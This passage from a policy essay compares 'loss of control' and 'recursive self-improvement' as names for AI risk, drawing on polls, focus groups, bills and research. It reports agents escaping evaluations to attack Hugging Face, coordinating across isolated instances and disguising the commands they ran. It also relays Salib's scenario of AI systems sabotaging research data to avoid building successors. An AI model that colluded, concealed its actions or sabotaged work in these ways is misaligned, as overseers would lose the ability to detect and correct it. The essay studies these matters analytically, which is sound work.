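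Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues think the messages about jobs did well because rising living costs made the threat feel immediate, and those about children did well because children's safety matters to people in both parties. They suggest existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

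The point about exponential growth applies most directly to RSI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people need to grasp how self-improvement compounds before they can see why regulation is urgent. If so, many listeners could understand the words of a warning about RSI and still find it unrealistic. But the researchers acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that they had no direct experimental evidence about AI. Their test can't show which explanation is correct, because losing a job differs from human extinction in all three ways.

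Each theme had three messages, so a single weak one can also distort the theme's result. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero.

None of the six themes was loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Existential risk was the closest, but extinction is a far more extreme outcome than a system that ignores a stop command. The low score for existential risk is a reason to doubt that extinction messages mobilise the public, but it is only weak evidence about how people respond to either phrase.

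The survey also took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which seems to have changed how some voters react. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women rated a script as they listened. In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

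The warnings from company leaders that had impressed British lawmakers failed with conservative American voters, while a real event involving loss of control but not RSI worked with both political groups. However, Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds and does not report scores or the number of participants. In July, it also found that people supported six proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, the name of the danger may affect support for regulation less than campaigners assume.

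### What people hear in "losing control"

Some people take "loss of control" to mean something other than what drafters of laws intend. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, professionals worried about their jobs described AI as part of a wider loss of control. One spoke of exploited workers, and another complained that rich people and "tech bros" wanted to put AI into everything for money. Their worry was about the power other people held over them, and an AI system that obeyed its owners perfectly would do nothing to relieve it.

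*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* describes a more encouraging experience with the phrase, during about five shifts of canvassing in New York for Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress. The canvasser told voters that people "could lose control over" AI, and about 90% of those who had already stopped to talk stayed for the full conversation. However, the canvasser personally judged which conversations had been persuasive.

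A reader replied that voters probably understood the phrase differently. The reader thought most hostility to AI concerns its use by large companies, governments and employers, which ordinary people can't control, and that few people would think of AI taking over unless they were discussing a film, but gave no data. Another commenter reported that people often ask whether AI will take over the world, as well as whether it will take their jobs. Both meanings are probably common, and a voter's agreement with the phrase doesn't show which one they have in mind.

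The word "control" also caused problems in *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, a face-to-face survey. It asked whether people would vote for a politician who supported "controls on developing more powerful AI", and at least one person thought this meant that politicians would gain control of the AI systems. The organiser changed "controls" to "limits", but some people who said they hated AI still answered that they would be much less likely to support such a politician. They seemed to remember only the last words, "more powerful AI". These observations come from 101 interviews, but they show that a short phrase can easily reverse an answer.

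### Polls that use the phrases

Three polls used wording close to one of the terms. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults in January 2025. Verasight, an American polling company, asked 1,690 people about their attitudes to AI.

| Poll | Statement or proposal | Agree or support |
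|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | There is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems", and Congress should ensure that it is addressed | 84% |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute | The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% |
| ControlAI | Prohibit AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
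| ControlAI | Prohibit AI that could recursively self-improve | 63% |
| ControlAI | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |
| Verasight | "I worry about losing control over decisions that affect my life due to AI" | 48% |

The 84% figure probably overstates how many voters believe in the danger. The statement combines two claims, so someone who wants Congress to act but doubts that the risk is serious has no accurate answer. People also tend to agree with poll statements when they hear no argument against them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions that offered an alternative or asked about a specific proposal. All eight figures are lower than agreement with any of the three statements about control.

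In the same survey, 57% of respondents preferred to ban a local data centre when the only alternative was one with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative was one with safeguards. Changing only the alternative therefore moved support by 19 points, more than a pollster could usually expect from changing the name of a risk.

ControlAI's poll comes closest to a side-by-side comparison of the two terms. In it, 63% supported prohibiting recursive self-improvement, and support for prohibiting AI that could break out was 12 points higher, a gap well beyond the usual sampling error of about two points. But breaking out is only one kind of loss of control, and a vivid one. The proposals also differ in substance, since someone may understand recursive self-improvement and still not want to ban it. ControlAI's summary reports only the share in support, so the other 37% could include both opponents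 and people who didn't know what the phrase meant.

Verasight's much lower figure reflects a different question. A voter can think that AI might escape its developers' control without feeling that it decides anything in their own life. Verasight also sorted everyone into agree or disagree, while the AI Policy Institute let people say they weren't sure. The same two words appearing in both polls is therefore not enough reason to combine the 84% and 48% results.

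The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that most of 2,000 American adults did not want human-level AI until developers could prove it "safe and controllable". Because that wording combines safety and control, the result doesn't show which of them respondents cared about. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 Americans answered open questions aloud. A few said without prompting that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control, but more respondents mentioned a lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation.

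People may also agree without acting. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

### An experiment that would compare the terms

No direct comparison of "loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement" has come to light. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning people to read one of five short texts, equal in length and attributed to the same source:

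| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| A | A warning about "loss of control" of AI |
| B | The same warning in plain words: people may be unable to direct, correct or shut down AI systems |
| C | A warning about "recursive self-improvement" of AI |
| D | The same warning in plain words: AI systems may build better AI systems, which then do that work better still |
| E | Neutral facts about AI |

Comparing A with C would show which term works better, and comparing B with D would show which idea works better when stated in plain language. If C did worse than D, the problem would be the name "recursive self-improvement" rather than the concern behind it.

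The survey should mainly measure support for specific safeguards, each described with its drawback. Researchers could ask about an off switch that outsiders test, even if this delays products, and about a limit on automated AI research, even if competitors abroad don't adopt one. If Entman's account of framing applies here, "loss of control" should raise support mainly for the off switch, and "recursive self-improvement" mainly for the limit on research. The survey should also ask about an unrelated proposal, such as age checks for chatbots. If a text raised support for that too, it would have made people more worried about AI in general without directing them to a particular remedy.

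Comprehension questions should come after the questions about safeguards, because the answer options could teach people what the terms mean. Respondents would first explain the danger in their own words, then choose among several meanings. For "loss of control", the wrong options could include companies using AI to control people and individuals losing control of their own lives. Researchers should keep people who misunderstood a term in the main analysis. If they dropped them, they would judge a confusing term only by the responses of people who understood it, and so overestimate how well it works.

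To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference when support is around 60%, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each of its five groups, or 7,500 in all. A poll of 1,000 people split between two wordings would reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more.

A similar test on lawmakers would be cruder but still possible. ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. If it had opened a randomly chosen half of those meetings with loss of control and the other half with recursive self-improvement, it could have reliably detected a difference of about 17 percentage points in the share of lawmakers who signed.

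## The dispute over which term to use

Without such an experiment, people have to argue from what each term means and leaves out, and they rarely compare the two directly. The closest they came to an open exchange was in September 2026, when Brakel answered the national leaders' call for human control with a demand to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI). More often, people use both ideas in one sentence. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,000 people signed in July, warned that people might be unable to understand or control AI systems if development sped up too much. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) lists senior staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Few people in the debate deny that RSI could lead to loss of control, but they disagree about which of the two to put first.

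### Ordinary words for any cause

Most people already know what it means to lose control of something, and AI researchers need such familiar words more than most experts do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes their way of talking about probabilities as foreign to ordinary listeners. A "10% chance of doom" may be shorthand for great uncertainty inside a lab, but to outsiders it sounds like a risk nobody would accept from a plane or a drug. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, shares the fear of a rapid cycle of self-improvement. But he used the language of control to describe what he expected if people built superintelligence without better alignment: "we will permanently lose control of it".

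Christiano had to add "permanently" to "loss of control" because the phrase alone also covers an agent that engineers stop after a weekend. It may also suggest something manageable, like a skid on an icy road, from which drivers usually recover. This is a real weakness, but a speaker who means permanent loss can fix it by adding one word.

"Loss of control" covers the risk whatever its cause. Human researchers might, without any help from AI, build a system too capable to control, and a warning about recursive self-improvement would not cover that. It also would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But because the term is so broad, it doesn't specify which activities should stop, so a company can sincerely oppose losing control without changing anything about its work.

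### An accident or a plan

"Loss" usually suggests something unintended. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that this misleads the public. OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI within a short time. People would read the results of experiments run by AI systems, review reports the systems had written, and try to check that the systems were still on task. Piper thinks most people don't know about this plan and would try to stop it if they did.

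She argues that people won't have enough time to supervise AI agents as their numbers grow. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and 10,000 AI agents, so each researcher supervises 20. If the company expands to 500,000 agents, each researcher has 1,000 to supervise and can give each one less than 30 seconds in an eight-hour day. The researchers would have to rely on other AI systems to tell them what the agents were doing. OpenAI is already moving in this direction. According to Piper, the share of its research computing that goes to running AI coders rose 100-fold in six months.

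The companies can reply that delegating work is different from losing control of it. A hospital director performs no operations but can still close an operating theatre. The companies have announced less human involvement in each step of the research, and Piper infers that people will also lose the ability to direct or stop it. Her inference is reasonable, because a director who can't understand the reports doesn't know when to close the theatre. She quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has written that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. "Planned loss of control" therefore fairly describes what the plan may lead to, but not what the companies say they want.

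Handover would go further, because people would give AI systems authority on purpose. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that executives at other companies were attacking the view, which they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and as insisting that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

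Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts the denial. He considers it consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and the closest he found to contrary evidence was one slide from a 2023 company presentation. He also thinks the accusation was badly worded, since anyone who uses a coding agent has already handed some decisions to AI. He argues instead that the companies have no plan for keeping control of superintelligence. In his view, their leaders know that handover is unpopular, so they speak vaguely of doing something democratic and hope that wiser AI systems will help them work out the rest.

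The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed one alternative, in which people keep control by having AI systems monitor other AI systems and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak concedes that people would quickly lose control on the current path, and that his approach needs a cap on the pace of progress that he doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz concludes that every plan other than not building superintelligence is either a handover or at least as bad. He has found the proposals he knows of unstable, but he hasn't shown that no stable one exists. Even so, his findings make a company's denial that it intends a handover less reassuring, because the company can mean it and still end up with one.

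People can also lose control without an accident or a plan. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that each decision to give a task to an agent can be sensible, while together those decisions leave people with formal authority but little effective control. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, likewise describes organisations giving away control one delegation at a time because nobody in them is in a position to refuse. This gives defenders of "loss of control" their best answer, since the word "loss" fits gradual processes as well as sudden ones, just as people can lose their savings through many small purchases or through burglary. The phrase does suggest an accident, but speakers who want to name a choice can say that people are "giving up control".

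### Whose control it was

Chin and colleagues cite an argument that people never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. This is unconvincing for a single agent, since an operator whose stop command worked on Monday and fails on Tuesday has lost the ability to stop it. The argument is stronger for AI development as a whole. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, observes that company leaders say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they can't stop because of China. If all of them were right, nobody would have any control to lose. Rhodes calls their helplessness a myth, with some justification, since any of these companies could train a smaller model next year and any of these governments could require a licence.

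A related complaint is that the phrase "loss of control" draws attention to the machine and away from its owners. Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, compares it to the story of Frankenstein's monster, which distracts people from the doctor. His example is a country that lets an American firm manage its electricity grid. The firm's AI may obey every command, but the country has still given up control and handed over a weapon that someone could use against it. Keeping humans in control of the AI would not reassure the country, because those humans work for the firm.

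Speakers can answer this by saying who has lost control and at what level, as Chin and colleagues do. People can check the claim that "OpenAI lost control of its test agents", while "humanity is losing control" is hard even to dispute. Under McKee's more demanding test, somebody has control only if they can notice that things are going badly wrong, object, shut the system down and undo its actions, and also stand to lose from a failure. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop the agents but did not detect the problem in time. Hugging Face had a great deal to lose but could not switch off agents that ran on another company's computers. By this test nobody controlled the agents, although no agent had taken power from anyone.

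### Something companies do

People who prefer the term RSI want to name an activity rather than a misfortune. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Thompson reports that Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, agreed with Coxon and said he feared "super intelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". His employer was already automating its research, so he did not have to guess how an agent might someday escape.

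The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has made an old warning more precise in China too. TMTPost's interview *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分*, whose headline calls the idea overheated and partly hype, likens AI warnings to cries of "wolf". For years the danger was called artificial general intelligence, superintelligence or out-of-control AI. RSI is a more specific name, and reporters can ask more specific questions about it. A company asked whether it will lose control will probably say that it takes safety seriously, but if asked what share of its research AI leads, it can give a number. Anthropic, for example, has estimated 26%.

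But that number does not measure RSI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the name "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case, in which AI systems do much of the work of producing, testing and installing successive improvements with little human direction. It also says that anyone who uses the term must specify how much people are involved and where. METR's measurements don't show this stronger case either, because people at Anthropic still did essential work. Being measurable is therefore mainly an advantage of the plainer term "automated AI research". People infer RSI from the measurements, and they do so at very different points.

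### Jargon, good news and a moving meaning

People who use "recursive self-improvement" in public almost always explain it. The Future of Life Institute added "AI that can build itself", and Thompson wrote of powerful models that build ever more powerful AI. The best defence of the term is that it is this easy to explain, but that also weakens the case for using it, because a speaker could just say "AI that builds better AI" instead.

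"Recursive self-improvement" also sounds pleasant. Most people know "self-improvement" from the titles of self-help books. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes models "teaching themselves autonomously to be more efficient and capable", a phrase that could come from an advertisement. Some companies do advertise self-improvement, while none advertises loss of control. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists start-ups called Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence, and quotes Recursive's promise of "safe, self-improving superintelligence".

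One reply is that a neutral name is more honest. Supporters expect faster cures and cheaper energy from RSI, critics expect disaster, and they need a shared word to argue about it. Speakers can still add their own warnings, as a physics professor does in the headline of the same Fortune article when he calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". This works better in an article, which has room for such a quote, than on a petition or in a poll question.

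A harder problem is that the meaning of RSI keeps broadening. In October 2026 Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group had to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI, but its members soon found that they disagreed about what RSI was. If it includes research in which AI does some steps and people do others, it already exists. If people only supply hardware and approve each step, they may keep approving steps they no longer understand. Conitzer compares them to judges, who find it hard to overrule a computer's "high-risk" label for a defendant even in a courtroom they know well.

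The group's proposed conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were picturing three different results. In the first, AI gets much better at what it does now, such as hacking and proving theorems. In the second, it also acts directly in the physical world, running factories and robots, but people can still follow its reasoning. In the third, it understands the world in ways that people can't grasp, so asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. People who imagine the first result when they hear "RSI" will find precautions meant for the third absurd.

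In the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the software consultant Heusser (2026) traces the term to a paper from about 2002 and accuses AI companies of quietly changing its definition as they pursue it. An earlier prediction was that in 2026 "RSI" would start to mean continual learning, or even just memory features, so that warnings about it would sound trivial. In 2026 the term mostly drifted towards meaning any use of AI in AI research instead. The prediction was still plausible, because an assistant that writes itself a note about how its user likes reports, and follows the note from then on, arguably meets the loose definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*.

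Another complaint is that RSI only means compounding improvement, which is nothing new. Language helped people develop better language, and engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades. But people did much of the work in every earlier round, which limited the speed and gave them chances to stop, and their share of the work is now shrinking. The term "recursive self-improvement" doesn't mention people, so a listener could understand every word and still miss the reason for concern.

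### Critics of both terms

Some critics think the whole vocabulary misleads. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to "rogue", a word that often accompanies "loss of control". He thinks it treats software as a person, which makes good headlines but hinders understanding. The word suggests a servant who has turned on a master, when the useful questions are who set the tasks, who designed the rewards and who left the network open.

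The details of the incidents, which Moody reports fairly, make this objection harder to sustain. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face. Some agents pressed others to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Moody admits that it is hard to describe this in words that don't sound human. Still, a writer can report that agents coordinated and concealed what they did without adding that they rebelled. Leaving out "rogue" doesn't make the events less serious, and the objection doesn't apply to "loss of control" because that term describes the situation people are in.

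Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term is. A group of agents is usually many copies of one model, with the same training and habits. To improve, the group needs a signal that can stand in for human judgement. Code and mathematics provide one, because a computer can check the answers. Developers let a model make many attempts, then train it to produce more text like those that passed. No such check exists for whether a question is worth studying. Salvaggio expects a loop without fresh input to repeat and distort its own output, like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker.

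His main evidence is a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The scientists then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they responded poorly to feedback and did not abandon approaches that were plainly failing.

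*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says the "self" can be a whole research operation, including its staff. This answers the question about the word but not Salvaggio's main point, because the staff may supply the fresh input. The measurements partly support him. METR found its doubling on well-specified tasks, the kind that computers can check, and Anthropic's own results on research judgement were much weaker than its results on speeding up code. But the measurements don't support the microphone comparison. Research at Anthropic sped up while people still supplied some of the judgement, and a loop that tests each change and discards the failures can keep improving, unlike a microphone. The study also tested the summer's models, and newer ones have followed.

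Outsiders can see a little of this. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. The system did so from a single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried many, and some appeared to work. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it. He takes this as a sign that AI can carry out many of the steps, but not that it can invent what a better successor would need.

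Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, dismisses fears of all-powerful models that escape human control and start thinking for themselves. He also calls the alarm over RSI a panic, but grants that RSI is concerning "on the face of it", because misaligned behaviour could spread from one model to the next. Models that were not all-powerful did escape human control for a time in 2026, whether or not they can think. His doubts about RSI are better supported, since nobody has shown a closed loop or a fault that grows over many generations. A few months earlier, sceptics could have made a stronger claim. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) described the intelligence explosion as a sixty-year-old idea with no empirical validation. METR has since measured an acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. That is evidence that AI can speed up its own development, though an explosion would require the speed-up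 to sustain itself.

A different suspicion is that AI companies benefit from the fear of catastrophe. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, starts with the cigarette makers of 1953, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a better method by talking about the end of civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the executives present themselves as the only people able to handle what they have made. He points out that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the statement on extinction and praising voluntary rules in the United States. A few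 months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but the motive is a guess, as he half admits. Many of those who gave the same warnings were academics with nothing to sell. Conitzer wonders whether any company would market a product by the damage it can do, although Garzón notes that years of such warnings have not stopped AI companies' share prices from rising. If executives hoped the subject would spare them regulation, they were wrong about Europe, where the Commission can now fine developers who ignore the risks of their most capable models. The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't fit neatly into Kayser-Bril's division between present and imagined harms, since a real company suffered it. His criticism therefore applies better to talk of extinction and to company forecasts of RSI than to "loss of control" as a description of what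 happened that summer.

### An AI that might not want to improve itself

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions whether RSI would happen at all. The classic argument is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so an AI that could improve itself would do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the usual reasons for fearing advanced AI and applies them to the AI. If nobody knows how to make a more capable system share its maker's goals, then an AI that builds a better AI has the same problem as people do. It could lose control of its own successor. (Words such as "want" and "fear" are metaphors here, as Salib notes. His argument needs only systems that act as if they had goals.)

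Copying the goal does not solve the problem. Suppose an AI is rewarded for each paper clip it makes, and it gives its successor the same rule. The successor is rewarded only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel. Suppose instead that they share one reward. The first AI may have learned in training to value bending wire into clips. Its smarter successor discovers that casting them in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's values it is wasting wire. The first AI can't simply copy its preference for bending wire either, because what it learned is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

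Joshua Gans made an economic version of the argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), but he assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating other AIs with narrower goals. Salib's version doesn't require that assumption. It depends on which of three abilities an AI acquires first: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, or aligning a successor with its own goals.

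| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people, according to Salib |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves as far as it can | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
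| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as far as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as far as it can | High |

Salib thinks it by far the most likely that AI will understand the risk before it can improve itself, and improve itself before it can solve alignment, because easier problems usually get solved first. Most people can understand the risk, and GPT-4 could already explain it, but few people can improve on the best AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while when AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

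His conclusion depends on how large the gain would be. Suppose an AI can make 60 million paper clips by itself. A successor with the same goal could make 100 million, and one with a different goal would make none. Building the successor is worthwhile only if the chance that it shares the goal is above 60%. If the successor could make 6 billion, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. An AI facing a very large gain might take the gamble, unless it was cautious by nature or almost certain to fail.

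There is also some evidence on each side of Salib's premises. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that alignment-related behaviour can shift within a few updates, and that proofs of stable goals exist only for idealised agents. Both findings support his view that a successor's goals are hard to guarantee. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes gave up their own success for the group, so copies of a model do not always treat one another as competitors.

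The argument applies only to the strict version of RSI, in which an AI system with goals of its own is free to decide whether to build a successor. In the version that companies practise, people order the work and AI systems carry it out. Anthropic can train a new model whether or not its current models have any goal of building a successor. Salib explicitly excludes this case, writing that tools people use to improve AI are a serious danger but not self-improvement in his sense. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he added that the leading labs were building systems specifically to help with AI research, so something unlikely to happen by accident might happen on purpose. The acceleration of 2026 therefore doesn't refute his prediction, but it is no less worrying for that.

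The two risks overlap when a company orders an AI system to build its successor and the system has goals that the company doesn't know about. The system might comply, do the job badly on purpose, or build a successor that serves the current system's goals instead of the company's. Salib imagines reluctant AI systems that corrupt researchers' data and plant bugs in their code to keep people from creating something more powerful. He presents this as a way AI might save people from themselves. But the researchers in his example avoid runaway self-improvement because they can no longer direct or correct the systems they work with, which is itself a loss of control.

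## How each term leads to different safeguards

People who warn about loss of control mostly want to prevent, detect or end it. They ask companies to test models, monitor agents, build working off switches, report incidents and prepare for emergencies. People who warn about recursive self-improvement (RSI) mostly want to slow or stop the process through limits on automated AI research, thresholds inside companies, pauses, and ways to verify what computing hardware is doing.

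Entman's account of framing would predict a split like this. But cause and effect may run the other way: someone who already wants a pause has good reason to talk about RSI. The proposals also fit the pattern less neatly after the autumn of 2026, when American politicians put forward four new ones:

- On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it long odds in Congress.
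- Days later, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act, which Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes from a summary of the bill.
- In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for stronger state rules, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
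- On 7 December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

Khanna and Becker both put "human control" in the titles of their bills, but the provisions restrict self-improvement. They apparently expect voters to respond to "human control" and need "self-improvement" to specify what companies must stop doing.

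| Proposal | Danger it names | Main safeguards | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Loss of control | Testing, risk tiers, incident reports | Mostly, though companies must also disclose how they use models to build others |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Loss of control | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Yes |
| Apollo Research's *Playbook* | Loss of control | Limits on access and permissions, monitoring, emergency plans | Yes |
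| National leaders' September call | Loss of human control | Testing, shared incident reports | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence beyond human control | Ban, pause, federal approval | **No:** it answers a fear about control with a pause |
| Manchester Compact | RSI | Oversight, disclosure, independent checks | **No:** it answers a fear about RSI without limiting research |
| Anthropic's policy | Automated AI research | A threshold, then logs, tests and outside review | **Partly:** the threshold leads mostly to monitoring |
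| Future of Life Institute's demands | RSI | Halt, licences, hardware verification | Yes |
| ControlAI's licensing plan | Superintelligence, including RSI and escape | Licences, prohibited capabilities | Joins the two |
| Khanna's planned bill | Both | Ban on RSI, licences, kill switches, sandbox standards | Joins the two |
| Newsom's recommendations | Both | Testing, emergency shutdown, power to cap RSI | Joins the two |
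| Becker-Bonta bill | Both | Cap on computing for RSI, waiting periods, monthly reports | Joins the two |

The exceptions show that a term only loosely determines the remedy. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders calls it "irresponsible" to let companies build more advanced products when their own leaders admit they are losing control. Someone else could start from the same admission and ask for better sandboxes. The choice between a ban and better sandboxes depends on whether better engineering could make today's AI controllable, which cannot be inferred from either term.

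### Telling routine development from RSI

A regulator who wants to limit RSI first has to decide which research counts. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank behind the warning levels for loss of control, began a separate project on this in August 2026. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026) announces an initial grant of $875,000 and a partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which supports the project and campaigns for immediate limits on RSI. IST is less committed to limits. It calls RSI a possible source of opportunity as well as risk, and wants guidance that would let development continue safely.

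The institute expects RSI to come from many small improvements to models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than a single breakthrough. If so, there will be no obvious moment to apply a rule. The institute adds that nobody has agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement by two conditions. An AI system must improve its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements. Fixing a small bug in training code does not meet the first condition. If a model discovers a much better training method but its successor only answers customers' questions, the second condition is not met.

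Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, began a series of essays with *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Jackson asks what RSI involves, what risks it poses today, how it differs from routine AI development, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The last question is about the setup around a model rather than the model itself, because the same model can do both routine and risky work.

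Three companies could use the same model, one that is good at writing training code, in different ways. In the first, an engineer asks it for a faster version of some code, reads the result and decides whether to run it. In the second, the model works as an agent and tries hundreds of versions overnight, but people wrote the test and approve the winner. In the third, the agent decides what to change, writes the test, judges the results and installs the change in the agent that will run the next round. The model would get the same score on a test of coding ability in all three cases, but only in the third can an error of judgement pass directly to the agent that judges the next round, with nobody in a position to notice it.

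A Chinese commentary from July offers one way to match safeguards to such set-ups. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) faults OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating what models can do without dividing up the loop itself, and proposes five tiers:

| Tier | What the AI does | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Automatic improvement towards a fixed goal | Isolated running, saved logs |
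| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Most of the research process | A special licence, continuous audits |
| 5 | Full RSI | No unsupervised development; top-level security and joint international assessment of every experiment |

The proposal also separates the steps of research so that no single system can propose, make and judge a change. People would approve every major change before it took effect, and outside bodies would get real access to the models. The proposal would break up the third company's arrangement but still allow the second company's overnight search.

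Real cases would still be hard to assign to a tier. Scribner reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. A regulator who focused on the human direction might choose tier 2 and ask for logs, while one who focused on how much of the work was automated might choose tier 4 and require a licence. Tiers still have an advantage over a ban, because choosing a neighbouring tier by mistake leads to too many or too few audits, whereas misapplying a ban either stops legal research or allows research that should be prohibited.

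### Containing agents and controlling them

After agents broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI companies quickly locked down their systems. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Ritika Verma, who helped write the warning levels, argues that locking systems down is not enough, because the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and people cannot contain or control what they cannot see.

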